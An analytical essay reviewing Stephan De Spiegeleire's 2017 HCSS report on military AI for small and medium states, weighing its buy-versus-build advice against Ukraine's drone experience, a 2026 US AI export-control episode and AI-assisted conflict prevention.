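# Stephan De Spiegeleire on how small and medium-sized states should respond to military AI

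## The 2017 report and its table of options

Stephan De Spiegeleire is a defence analyst and the principal scientist of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute that advises governments, companies and non-governmental organisations on security. In 2017 he and two colleagues, Matthijs Maas and Tim Sweijs, wrote a report on what artificial intelligence means for small and medium-sized force providers. These are states that contribute armed forces to their own and their allies' defence but cannot match the spending of a great power. The report's main example is the Netherlands. They advised such states to let larger allies develop the AI that helps soldiers fight, to buy it when it is worth buying, and to put national effort into other ways AI might improve security, such as preventing conflicts.

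De Spiegeleire came to AI from defence planning. According to his profile as a non-resident scholar, *Stephan De Spiegeleire*, he started as a Soviet specialist and then spent nearly ten years at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, rising to Director for Defense and Security at RAND Europe. Three-year posts at institutes in Germany and France interrupted that work, and he has worked in the Netherlands since 2004. His main field is security foresight and capabilities-based planning. Capabilities-based planners start with what a force must be able to achieve before considering what equipment it needs, and the 2017 report follows the same order.

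He had already made the broad argument in public, in a talk called "And Now… The Future!" at the European Defence Agency's annual conference in Brussels on 10 November 2016. The conference was titled "A third industrial evolution or revolution in defence?" and drew some 500 people from governments, armed forces, industry and think tanks, according to the agency's *Federica Mogherini opens EDA Annual Conference 2016* (2016). *Breakthrough speech at European Defense Agency* (2016), published by his institute, HCSS, described the talk as a call for Europe to lead the transition to a "post-industrial" form of armed force. A footnote in the 2017 report explains why he and his co-authors prefer that term to the "industrial" of the conference's title. They think new ways of organising people, such as the modern firm and the division of labour, drove the industrial revolution more than steam and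 iron did. They also expect the coming age to be organised around networks, as the industrial age was around the production line.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017) develops this view at length. The report belongs to HCSS's War Studies Program, which the Dutch Ministry of Defence helped fund, though the authors state that the views are theirs alone. The ministry had already devoted its Future Force Conference of February 2017, with some 1,200 participants, to one of the report's central ideas, the "defence and security ecosystem". The authors call the report a think-piece and admit that they are neither AI specialists nor military planners. They see this as partly an advantage, because it leaves them freer to question what armed forces are for.

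### The complaint about existing work

De Spiegeleire and his co-authors complain that most writing on military AI assumes future armed forces will look much like today's and do the same things better. HCSS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a web page that summarises the report, adds that most studies jump quickly from AI to autonomous weapons. The authors find this strange because analysts of health, education and finance expected AI to change what those fields do, not only how fast they do it.

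The best example De Spiegeleire and his colleagues give is a 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a committee of civilian experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board found autonomous systems most useful when decisions must be quick, data are large or mixed, communications fail, coordination is complex, or missions are dangerous or very long. De Spiegeleire and his colleagues point out that all these conditions apply to preventing a conflict as much as to fighting one, yet the board drew its worked examples from protection, battlespace awareness, the use of force and logistics. They do not dispute most of its recommendations, but they object that the board looked for places to insert AI into existing forces.

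They compare the problem with fire. Cities in rich countries burned down regularly into the early twentieth century but no longer do. Better fire engines helped, but in their view building codes and similar rules helped more. A planner who thinks only about defeating the enemy's army is like a city that buys fire engines but never inspects its buildings.

A longer historical argument supports the comparison. The authors say that humans used intelligence both to make weapons and to cooperate with strangers, and that cooperation mattered more. Neanderthals were stronger than *Homo sapiens* and had bigger brains, but they still died out. The authors infer that AI, as a new source of intelligence, may do more to change how societies organise their security than to improve their weapons. Even if the prehistory is right, this is an argument by analogy. It gives a defence ministry a reason to look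 beyond weapons, but no estimate of what it would gain by doing so.

The complaint is based on the authors' reading of public sources, and they don't count how many studies fit the pattern. But it still holds up. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also describes the debate as typically focused on tactical uses, autonomous weapons and targeting, and sets out to move beyond that focus.

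### Three types of AI and four layers of defence

To widen the view, De Spiegeleire and colleagues sort AI by how much it can do and defence by who is doing it. They distinguish three types of AI:

- **Narrow AI** equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. Their examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, spam filters and the guidance systems of anti-missile guns.
- **General AI** meets the full range of human performance across any task.
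- **Superintelligence** exceeds human intelligence across any task.

The authors also treat these as successive generations, and use Google to illustrate how one might lead to the next. The company's search engine, mail filter, maps and driverless cars each learn about people and their surroundings for one purpose. Managers have a commercial reason to connect them, because each product improves when it can use what the others have learned. As the connections multiply, the authors argue, the combined system moves towards general AI. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because they show why a company would pool its data but not why pooled specialist systems would acquire general ability.

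De Spiegeleire and his co-authors take their dates for general AI from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors put little faith in such figures, citing a review of 95 AI predictions that could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts. But they argue that the first two dates fall within the service life of ships and aircraft that armed forces were then buying, so a defence ministry that ignores general AI is already betting that it will not arrive in that time.

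The layers of defence are four concentric circles. The armed force is at the centre, with the people and weapons that carry out operations. The second circle is the ministry of defence and its supporting bodies, which recruit, buy, budget and administer. The third is the whole of government, meaning every public body with some responsibility for security. Dutch examples include joint work on cybersecurity, counterterrorism and water security, although the authors find that in most governments these bodies still work separately.

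The outermost circle is the defence and security ecosystem, which consists of companies, researchers, civil groups and citizens, at home or abroad, who could help to achieve security aims. The authors imagine app developers working on problems in fragile regions, and farmers, fishermen or mothers with smartphones acting as "agents of stability" where they live. They place their highest hopes in this layer, but concede that it remains mostly a concept and becomes visible only when a threat makes people rally.

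### The option table

The report's central grid has the layers as rows and the types of AI as columns. The authors call it an option space, meaning a map of where a state could invest.

| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | General AI and superintelligence (two columns in the original) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Monitor the frontrunners and acquire opportunistically | Review how robust the current force structure is |
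| Ministry of defence | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| Whole of government | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities; for superintelligence, start a dialogue with all stakeholders |
| Defence and security ecosystem | Explore new niches | Explore new niches; for superintelligence, face existential challenges and opportunities and rethink defence fundamentally |

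The top-left cell covers narrow AI that helps armed forces do their present fighting tasks better, which may be called combat AI. Nearly all the literature the authors found belongs there, as does most of the effort of the frontrunners, the states that spend the most on it, above all the United States and China. The other entries are much vaguer. The ministry and whole-of-government rows use the same wording for narrow AI, and "explore new niches" doesn't identify any. The grid is more useful for finding unexplored areas than for deciding what a government should do in them.

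A second version of the table, in the report's conclusion, adds codes to each row. The authors adapted them from the business terms B2B (trade between businesses) and B2C (sales to customers). A2A means one armed force acting against or with another. The ministry's row has A2D and D2D, where D stands for defence organisation; the whole-of-government row has D2G and G2G; and the ecosystem's row has E2E and E2I, where I stands for the individual. The authors attach similar codes to twelve possible uses of AI, so a reader can place each use in the table.

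Algorithmic targeting has the code A2A. A pilot who identifies a ground target by eye has to fly within range of air defences. Radar allows a safer distance but raises too many false alarms. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA was therefore funding software that could recognise targets in radar data accurately and in real time, and a start-up had built a prototype. Algorithmic targeting is a clear example of the top-left cell because the user is an armed force, the task is one it already performs, and the software does only one thing.

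Document classification, coded D2G and G2G, is two rows lower in the table. Defence organisations often have to move information from a highly classified network to a less classified one. Usually a person must first check that nothing secret goes with it, which is slow and leads to mistakes. The authors suggest that a system such as IBM's Watson could read the documents instead. They also extend the idea to sharing between allies. Microsoft had built neural networks, called CryptoNets, that take in encrypted data and return encrypted answers. With such a tool, allied intelligence services could search for patterns in their combined data without revealing the data to one another. This is still narrow AI, but it has little to do with combat, and hospitals that want to learn from each other's patient records have much the same problem.

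Societal resilience, a society's capacity to contain violence and resist disruption, has the codes G2I and E2I and falls mainly in the table's bottom row. The authors ask whether armed forces could encourage a wide network of outside partners to strengthen a society's "immune system" against conflict. They name no working system for this option and don't tie it to a single type of AI, so it has no clear column in the table.

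The full list of twelve uses is more conventional than the argument around it. Eight carry the A2A code, alone or with others. The other four are cyber operations, document classification, conflict prevention and resilience. The authors acknowledge that the list reflects the existing literature's focus on armed forces. As a result, they had the fewest examples for the part of the table they recommend most strongly.

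### Down and to the right

An arrow runs across the table from top left to bottom right, and the authors' general advice to smaller states is to move their effort in that direction.

The case for moving down the table starts with the defence market, where secrecy and a small number of suppliers make equipment for the armed force expensive and its purchase political. A ministry's personnel, procurement and stock systems are more like a large company's, so they can use AI from the civilian economy. Across the whole of government, the authors expect learning software to find connections that officials miss. They wonder, for instance, whether the European civil servants who protect farmers from foreign imports know how those policies affect young people in North Africa, and so Europe's own security. They see the best prospects in the ecosystem, especially for prevention and resilience.

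Moving to the right rests instead on the authors' expectation that the line between civilian and military technology will blur as AI becomes more general. Sensors, data and algorithms that hospitals use to predict illness might also serve security purposes, if the public agrees. No defence ministry could outspend Google or Amazon on such technology, and the authors suggest that this may put small states on a more equal footing with large ones if they are quick to work with what the companies build. There was no general AI to buy in 2017. The verbs in the right-hand cells are "review", "identify", "explore" and "rethink", so moving to the right meant planning and discussion before any purchase.

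The report is slightly inconsistent about how firm this second half of the advice is. In the executive summary, the authors favour a portfolio focused on "the lower and the right" of the table, and make only the bottom-right corner depend on how the trend towards superintelligence develops. A few pages before the conclusion's closing assessment, they recommend the move to the right without conditions. In that assessment, they recommend the lower part outright but make the whole move to the right depend on the same trend.

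The difference matters to a ministry with a limited budget. The list of recommendations, which is the same in both places, supports the more cautious reading. It recommends that smaller states start designing their capabilities, partnerships and policies around "the lower regions" of the table. For superintelligence, the recommendation is to start thinking about it and to engage with people who already are.

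## The case for buying combat AI from larger allies

For combat AI, the option table's advice to small states is to monitor the frontrunners and acquire opportunistically. De Spiegeleire and colleagues leave room for exceptions, since they expect some projects in this area to be worth a small state's own research money. They never set out the argument for this advice step by step, but it depends on four premises:

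- Combat technology keeps getting dearer.
- The United States will spend far more on combat AI than any small state can.
- Allies can buy the results at better value than they would get by building their own.
- The money that small states save does more for their security elsewhere.

The authors cite outside sources on prices and on American spending. For the other two premises they rely mostly on their own judgement.

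### Rising prices and Ukraine's cheap weapons

For evidence on prices, the authors cite two 2016 articles on the economics of defence procurement, Keith Hartley's on cost escalation in Britain and Edward Keating and Mark Arena's on defence inflation. They also repeat a 1979 joke about the rising cost of military aircraft by Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive. He predicted that in 2054 the entire US defence budget would buy a single plane, which the air force and navy would have to share, with three and a half days a week each. The authors conclude from this record that a focus on combat AI is very likely to prove exorbitant.

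The history of aircraft prices doesn't establish that combat AI will become more expensive. A manufacturer has to build every fighter separately, whereas a developer who has trained a program to recognise tanks can copy it onto ten thousand drones for almost nothing. Combat AI could still become more expensive, because drones, sensors and training data cost money.

Ukraine has since provided a test. In August 2026 the Dutch State Secretary for Defence, Boswijk, spoke at the Vatican about visiting Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces. In the speech, which the Dutch government published, he described AI systems that process live drone video, identify possible targets and calculate the chance of success. Brovdi's staff estimated that the average cost of killing one Russian soldier had fallen to $969, while recruiting, training, equipping and deploying that soldier cost about $58,000.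 Boswijk concluded that AI and similar innovations can help a small democratic country hold off a far bigger authoritarian one.

Ukrainian forces have also become much faster at identifying and engaging new targets. This took them between 12 and 48 hours before 2022 and 3 to 15 minutes by 2025, according to *ReArm Europe*, a paper by Stijnman (2025) for the Dutch research institute Clingendael. Ukrainian companies had trained small AI models on small datasets for particular equipment, such as drones, and the armed forces had combined these models with DELTA, a cloud system that pools their data. The drones' rotors, batteries and airframes had changed only incrementally.

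The $969 is an average cost per death, not the price of a weapon, and Boswijk didn't break it down, so nobody can tell from it how much of the saving came from AI and how much from cheap drones. Ukraine also has an advantage the Netherlands lacks, because Brovdi's staff learn from every mission which drone and software version worked best. Still, Ukraine's experience is hard to reconcile with a general rule that effective combat technology keeps getting more expensive. The rule may hold for fighter aircraft, but there was no good reason to extend it to AI as a whole.

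This doesn't by itself favour building over buying, since buyers also benefit from cheap weapons, but it does affect which countries a ministry should watch. The 2017 survey of other armed forces covered China, Israel, Russia and the United States, and a ministry that monitored only those four would have missed much of what Ukraine was learning.

### American spending

The claim that the United States will outspend any small state has held up much better, although the figure behind it is shaky. De Spiegeleire and colleagues put American spending on the Third Offset strategy, the Pentagon's plan to keep a technological lead over its rivals, at up to $18 billion, and say a significant part of this was for AI. Their footnote cites a December 2015 Reuters article with a range of $12–15 billion in its headline, for early work on new technologies in general.

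Even the lower figure is enough for their purpose. Ten years later, Boswijk's predecessor, Tuinman, wanted to invest 310 million euros in unmanned systems and other innovations during 2025, according to Defense Mirror's *Netherlands to Spend $352M on Drones, AI in 2025* (2025). That is about 3% of $12 billion, and only part of the money was for AI.

Tim Sweijs gave a similar account of the frontrunners at a hearing on AI held by the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence on 10 October 2018. He drew on the 2017 report and a second one about the Royal Netherlands Army, according to HCSS's *Tim Sweijs at the European Parliament SEDE Public Hearing*. Singh (2018), in *AI: The security disruptor*, quotes him as saying that the United States, China and Russia were investing heavily to make their current forces more effective and efficient. He added that they intended "to bring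 about disruptive changes" that would give them a military edge.

That addition makes the advice to hold back riskier to follow. The 2017 report mostly treats the frontrunners' combat AI as an expensive way of doing the same things better. If the frontrunners also want disruption, a small state that waits could face methods of fighting it cannot counter. But Singh also warns that countries that rush undertested AI into service could lose control of events, much as automated trading programs can crash a market. That danger favours patience, because a state that waits to buy lets the frontrunners find the faults.

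### Value for money when a supplier can withdraw

The authors suggest that buying gives better value than building, but they don't compare prices. In the executive summary they write that American products, though expensive, may be "better" value than anything a small European state could develop. In the conclusion they change this to "far better". The only precedent they give is that the Dutch defence industry had benefited from allies' research in recent large procurement projects, which they don't name.

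European governments' purchases suggest that they consider buying from allies good value. According to European Commission figures in the European Parliament's *Report on European Defence Readiness 2030*, 78% of the defence equipment that EU states bought between February 2022 and June 2023 came from outside the Union. The United States supplied two thirds of that, or about half of the total. But these purchases are weak evidence about long-run value, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had just begun and governments wanted weapons quickly.

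The value of a purchase also depends on whether the supplier keeps supplying. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025) explored this risk through a fictional scenario in *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, part of a Clingendael study for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD and the national authority for digital infrastructure. In the story, Donald Trump tells the EU in late 2025 to give up Chinese technology or lose access to American AI. The EU must also drop most of its ethical rules on AI, and it complies. A few years later, only the United States and China have highly advanced systems, while European armed forces depend on second-tier technology. Gomes and colleagues rate the scenario's impact as high on all six national security interests they consider, but they don't estimate its likelihood.

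In this story the United States wins concessions from Europe by threatening to cut it off, but never does so. A dependent buyer can therefore lose a great deal even while its systems keep working.

On 19 May 2026, the main political groups in the European Parliament warned about dependence on foreign companies for advanced AI (Agence Europe, *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*). On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). This was the first time the US government had used export controls to limit access to an AI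 model.

About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary reopened Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic's customers still had little certainty about the future, because the government had not published its new framework for advanced models by October. One of the open questions in Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

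The interruption lasted 19 days and involved general-purpose models, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons, and Europe was not the target. The administration's stated concern was that a way around Fable's safeguards could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic considered this a minor problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Allied users still lost a service within hours because of a dispute between the US government and an American company. A defence ministry that relied on such a service would have had no time to replace it.

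An example with invented numbers, not taken from the 2017 report, shows how much this risk matters. Suppose that buying a system costs 40 and yields security worth 100 if access holds, but nothing if it fails. Building a weaker system costs 50 and yields 60 for certain, a net gain of 10. If *p* is the probability that access holds, the expected net gain from buying is 100*p* − 40, so buying is better when *p* is above one half.

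An ally would have to be quite unreliable to fall below one half, and the threshold is lower if the buyer can keep using what it has bought. A ministry with its own copy of a program may get some use from it after the supplier stops updating it. If that use is worth 30, buying is better whenever *p* is above about 0.29. A customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't have this fallback because, as Rozenshtein notes, the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) never leave the company's servers.

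But *p* has to be the probability that the ministry still has access to the system when it needs it. That will often be in a crisis, when the supplier's own forces may want the same things or its government may disagree with the buyer's. A ministry can learn little about this probability from years of reliable service in peacetime. The assumption that building is certain to work is also too optimistic, since projects fail and owners sell their companies. In another of the Clingendael scenarios, the Dutch government has to block Alphabet, Google's parent company, from taking over a radar company that supplies the Dutch armed forces.

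### Software is easier to enter than fighters

De Spiegeleire and colleagues partly answer the fear of dependence. They write that a small state can't build a sixth-generation fighter but can apply existing open-source AI. Because AI consists of algorithms that are mostly not specific to defence, they think it is an easier field to enter than many kinds of military hardware, though "by no means easy".

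They imagine non-combat uses, such as software that detects early signs of trouble, finds out which actions calm a conflict, or helps other countries respond when a politician stirs up sectarian hatred. They use the comparison to encourage small states to work on such software, not to suggest that they should build combat AI.

The reasoning still applies to combat AI. If a small state can adapt open-source software to recognise an approaching conflict, it can probably adapt some to recognise a vehicle, and Ukraine's small models suggest that this is worth doing. Suppose the cost of building in the illustration falls from 50 to 30. Building then has a net gain of 30, so buying is better only if *p* is above 0.7. A supplier has to be more reliable to justify buying when the field is easier to enter, so the authors' reassurance about software weakens their advice to buy it.

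How much it weakens the advice depends on the product. A small state can build small models for particular tasks, but not the most advanced general models. Gomes and colleagues find that even the European countries together lag behind the United States and China. For those models, as for fighters, a small state must realistically either buy or go without. With the numbers above, buying is better than going without if *p* is more than 0.4. The advice to buy is therefore more convincing for large systems that a small state could never develop than for cheap software that its own engineers could write and keep.

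### The fear of falling behind

Some Dutch officers think this attitude is too relaxed. General Eichelsheim, the Chief of Defence, told a military intelligence seminar in 2022 that "lagging behind is not an option in this race", according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence. He warned that China would probably have weapons systems able to operate fully autonomously in all domains within 15 years. He said the EU had led AI research ten years earlier, but China had since overtaken it, partly by drawing companies such as Alibaba and Huawei into military development.

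Eichelsheim's fear is reasonable, because combat AI might decide a war before a small state's other investments have time to matter. Boswijk said the time between finding a target and striking it has shrunk from hours to seconds. An army that still needs hours can't wait for a good product to come on the market and then train its soldiers to use it. Black also argues that a military's competitiveness increasingly depends partly on access to talent, data and computing power, and a state that only buys finished products may acquire little of any of them.

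Yet Eichelsheim's warning doesn't show that the Netherlands must build combat AI itself. When he spoke of what "we" might lose, he variously meant the Netherlands, the EU and the West as a whole. If American systems keep the alliance ahead of China, a small ally can meet his concern by buying them, as long as it can count on access.

Buying is a weaker answer to the argument of Stijnman, a Dutch army lieutenant colonel on secondment to Clingendael. He starts from a December 2024 warning by the director of Dutch military intelligence that Russia could be ready for an armed conflict with NATO before 2030. Much of the equipment that European states want to buy under the EU's rearmament plan will enter service only after that year. Stijnman therefore proposes using AI to connect the weapons they already have, so that air defence, artillery, drones and ammunition supply work together. He calls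 this architectural innovation, a business research term for changing how the parts of a product fit together without changing the parts much. He would leave generative AI, which China is exploring as an assistant for commanders, until after 2030.

De Spiegeleire and his co-authors advised small states to leave this kind of combat AI to others. But the frontrunners have little reason to write software for the mix of equipment that European armies own. Stijnman doesn't expect individual manufacturers to solve the problem either, and wants the European Defence Agency to help coordinate the work. If he is right, small states can't simply buy the combat AI they need first, and waiting for opportunities would waste the years before 2030. However, he gives no costs, and he admits that Ukraine connected its Soviet-era and Western weapons only because it was fighting for survival.

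His timetable also casts doubt on the premise that the money saved does more good elsewhere, for instance in prevention and resilience. The 2017 report has no figures for that comparison. A ministry that fears an attack within five years has good reason to value working air defences more than a ministry planning for several decades does, even if prevention would be the better investment over the longer period.

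Dutch policy has moved towards more production at home and in Europe. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence Strategy for Industry and Innovation (DSII) 2025-2029* (2025) aims for greater European strategic autonomy. A 2026 foreign policy strategy calls for Europe to play "as autonomous a role as possible" in its own defence, according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch government Europe can no longer rely on US for its security* (2026), though the strategy keeps NATO as a main pillar. In his Vatican speech, Boswijk wanted Europe itself to "understand, produce, and use" technologies such as AI, but he committed the Netherlands to acquiring military AI as well as developing it.

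## Where small states could specialise: prevention, resilience and diplomacy on superintelligence

The advice to buy combat AI makes sense only if a small state has a better use for its own money and people. De Spiegeleire and colleagues suggest preventing conflicts, making societies more resilient to them, and perhaps bringing governments together over the control of superintelligence. They give a working example only for prevention.

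### Prevention as a kind of medicine

The authors observe that armed forces still put most of their effort into responding to conflicts that have already begun. Medicine has likewise long focused on treating people who are already ill. Some medical researchers want to change this through "P4" medicine, which is predictive, preventive, personalised and participatory. Machine-learning programs would constantly analyse large amounts of data, from molecules and cells to scans and living conditions. Doctors could then identify who is likely to fall ill and act early with measures suited to the individual, while patients take an active part in staying healthy. Supporters expect better health and an end to the constant rise in costs.

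De Spiegeleire and his co-authors ask whether defence could change in the same way. Data and algorithms might reveal what drives people, even specific individuals, towards violence. AI could then help to "nudge" potential fighters away from it, influencing their choices without force.

The analogy is weakest at the fourth P. A patient usually wants to be healthy and agrees to the tests, but a man considering joining an armed group hasn't asked anyone to change his mind and may not know that anyone is trying. A footnote cites the medical researchers Leroy Hood and Stephen Friend, who expected the social barriers to P4 medicine to be harder to overcome than the technical ones. This is probably even more true of the barriers in security.

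### The Redirect Method

The authors take their main example, the Redirect Method, from a 2016 article in *Wired*. Jigsaw, Google's in-house technology incubator and think tank, developed it to counter recruitment by Islamic State (ISIS). Its staff identified words and phrases that people attracted to ISIS often search for. When somebody searched Google for one of them, an advertisement appeared beside the results. It linked to a YouTube channel, in Arabic or English, of existing videos that Jigsaw thought would undermine the group's message. They included testimony from former extremists, imams condemning ISIS, and secret footage from inside its territory.

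In a pilot of about two months, more than 300,000 people reached these channels. Searchers clicked on the advertisements three or four times as often as in a typical campaign. Those who clicked watched the most effective playlists for more than twice as long as the best estimates of viewing time for YouTube as a whole.

These figures measure attention, not recruitment or violence. Students and journalists also search for ISIS material, so the total doesn't show how many viewers had any sympathy for the group. The viewing time also covers only the most effective playlists, which makes the result look better. In one place the authors are suitably careful to credit AI only with getting some potential fighters to look at videos opposed to their beliefs. But they also suggest that Jigsaw was arguably better at deradicalisation than defence organisations had been, although the pilot did not compare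 the two.

Later research has not settled whether the method works. In a limited evaluation published in 2018, Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation found that the advertisements could put counter-extremist videos in front of people searching for violent jihadist material. But they argued that evaluators should ideally look for clear changes in what potential sympathisers believe or do, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019).

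*New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* reports that most evaluations of counterspeech (messages that answer extremist ones) still rely on limited measures of reach and engagement. It describes two attempts by Facebook and outside organisations to do better. One was an A/B test, in which researchers compare what users do after seeing a message with what other users do without seeing it. In the other, people who searched for neo-Nazi or white supremacist terms saw a link to groups that help people leave such movements. The published figures from Jigsaw's pilot include no comparison like the one in an A/B test.

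The method has spread anyway. Jigsaw's partner Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights organisation, used it in the United States against white supremacist and Islamist extremism, as the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism* describes. Practitioners have used it in more than 39 countries and 24 languages, according to the European Commission's *The Redirect Method (TRM)* (2023). Because the methodology is open source, a small state can adopt it easily, but so can other states, so specialising in it would hardly make a small state distinctive.

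### Forecasting conflict

Prevention is already late by the time a person searches for ISIS videos. The P4 idea also requires forecasts of where violence will break out. One cited example is the CIA's 2016 claim that it could anticipate social unrest up to three to five days ahead. That is enough time to close an embassy but not to address the causes of the unrest.

Researchers can now forecast conflict further ahead, though without much precision. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), by a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, presents models that estimate how many people will die in violent conflict each month in each cell of a fine geographical grid. Up to a year ahead, the models consistently outperformed simpler benchmarks based on past conflict. But the researchers acknowledge that forecasts at this level of detail are very uncertain, which limits their practical use. They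 attribute the uncertainty partly to the nature of violent conflict itself and partly to gaps in the data, which governments could help to fill.

The Munich team therefore predicts a range of outcomes with a probability for each, rather than a single number. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025) explain in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that this is closer to what policymakers need, because a single estimate hides the small chance that a conflict escalates catastrophically. Suppose that a rebellion in one district reliably kills about 100 people a year, while another district has a 95% chance of peace and a 5% chance of a war that kills 2,000. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both, so a minister who sees only that number can't tell them apart. Yet prevention has more to offer in the second district, because the war there has not started.

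Forecasting is a more plausible speciality for a small state than the Redirect Method. A university team can do useful forecasting work, and the state doesn't need a large army or a company like Google. But someone still has to know what would calm the second district, and persuade a government to pay for it when there is a 95% chance that nothing would have happened anyway. The authors hoped that AI would also find out which actions work, but they had no example of it doing so.

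### The conflict model and the resilience model

Resilience is the more theoretical of the two security proposals. De Spiegeleire had already worked on it at HCSS, notably in a 2015 report whose Latin title turns the maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war" into advice to prepare for peace. He and his colleagues think the media pay too much attention to "agents of conflict" and too little to "agents of resilience", the people who help a society contain violence. In the 2017 report they contrast two ways of thinking about security:

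| | Conflict model | Resilience model |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Agents of conflict | Agents of resilience |
| Agents' aim | Disruption | Normal life |
| Ties between agents | Strong | Weak |
| Form of organisation | Mostly organised groups | Individuals, perhaps in networks |
| Government's effort | Military and psychological operations, in response | Nurturing resilience, in advance |
| Government's means | Force | Nudges |
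| Desired effect | Stop the conflict or win it | Immunity to conflict |

People who might calm a dispute often don't know one another, whereas an armed group already has leaders and a common purpose. The authors therefore want armed forces to encourage a network of outside partners, though not to command it. They want to build resilience both at home and in other countries, and better data and algorithms could help by showing what strengthens or weakens it. They note that resilience at home was a significant part of defence planning during the Cold War, then was neglected until terrorism, refugees and populism revived interest.

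But normal life is not always worth protecting. Under a brutal government, peaceful protesters may cause the disruption, while the secret police want everything to stay as it is. The authors partly avoid this problem by describing resilience as a defence against excesses of violence, not against all change. But a foreign ministry that supports "agents of resilience" abroad must still decide who they are, and that remains a political choice even with better data.

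### Privacy, nudging and invading armies

Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's head of research, said the Redirect Method was not designed to lead to arrests or surveillance. Jigsaw guided people to the videos but did not seek to track or identify them. A government that wants to understand what drives conflict person by person would need personal data, so it would find it hard to make the same promise.

It would also make many mistakes. Imagine a population of one million in which 100 people will join an armed group. A program correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 future fighters and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A police file could do those 10,000 people a great deal of harm. The Redirect Method is easy to accept partly because its advertisements do little to the people they reach, even when they are irrelevant.

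Nudging raises a further objection, even if the government keeps no files. Officials who try to change citizens' beliefs are doing something close to propaganda, and they could use the same tools against a political opponent. De Spiegeleire and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and "computational propaganda" could turn the public against AI. Yet their twelve uses of AI include analysing target audiences, which they say may involve shaping public opinion with carefully written messages.

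De Spiegeleire and his co-authors reply that the public may accept AI for prevention and resilience far more readily than autonomous weapons. They also want open discussion of the legal, ethical and privacy questions beforehand, and some public oversight of companies such as Google. The comparison with weapons is not very reassuring, because voters may well judge a government more strictly for nudging them than for aiming weapons at an enemy. They also admit that they can't assess how far earlier ill-advised initiatives, such as wider surveillance powers against terrorism, had already damaged public trust. This is a serious gap because their proposal relies on people's willing participation.

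Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised a different doubt, because redirecting searches and calming villages will not stop an armoured column. The examples De Spiegeleire and his co-authors gave suit terrorism and civil conflict much better than an attack that a foreign president has decided on. However, they still foresaw a need for forces that intervene "heavily" and late in a conflict, and asked for a better balance between those forces and early action.

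Resilience at home seems most likely to help with deterrence. An attacker has less to gain from invading a country that can keep its power stations, hospitals and government working under fire, and whose people will not cooperate with an occupier. But Ukraine's experience suggests that resilience adds to the effect of air defences and artillery and can't replace them. Forecasting and work in fragile countries may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would do little to deter a Russian attack.

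### Who would convene governments on superintelligence?

The last of the report's seven recommendations is to engage with people who already think about superintelligence. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors think this may open new ways of talking to China and Russia. They agree with most analysts they read that superintelligence could bring major, perhaps existential, threats. They suggest starting a discussion of AI ethics from the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers agreed at a conference in 2017.

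In the executive summary, the authors imagine governments worldwide working together on the control of AI while still building up their own AI capabilities, and suggest that small and medium-sized powers "may actually be well positioned" to lead the effort. In the conclusion, they only ask whether the initiative is more likely to come from a relatively big or a relatively small country. They give no argument for the bolder claim in the summary. One possible argument is that rivals will trust a host who is not competing with them, but a small host has little to offer or withhold if they refuse to cooperate.

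The question has become more urgent since 2017. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors wrote then that most experts expected general AI by the middle of the century, with superintelligence following relatively quickly. They also noted that Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, expected machines to be smarter than people by 2029. By September 2025 Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, was writing that races towards both general AI and superintelligence were "well underway", though he did not say when either would arrive.

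He wrote this as chair of a commission that is part of a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023. The summits are the best available test of whether a country like the Netherlands can bring great powers together over a difficult technology. But they concern military AI, such as targeting software and decision aids, so they cannot show whether those powers would agree to control superintelligence.

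The Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission at the first summit, and HCSS ran its secretariat. Sweijs was its scientific adviser and Maas one of its outside experts, though De Spiegeleire does not appear among those listed in GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The commissioners' central idea is that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical safeguards into a system from the start. Their five core recommendations are:

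- to base military AI on international law and ethical principles;
- to agree, in legally binding form, that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons;
- to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
- to set up a permanent international dialogue;
- to create a central network of experts.

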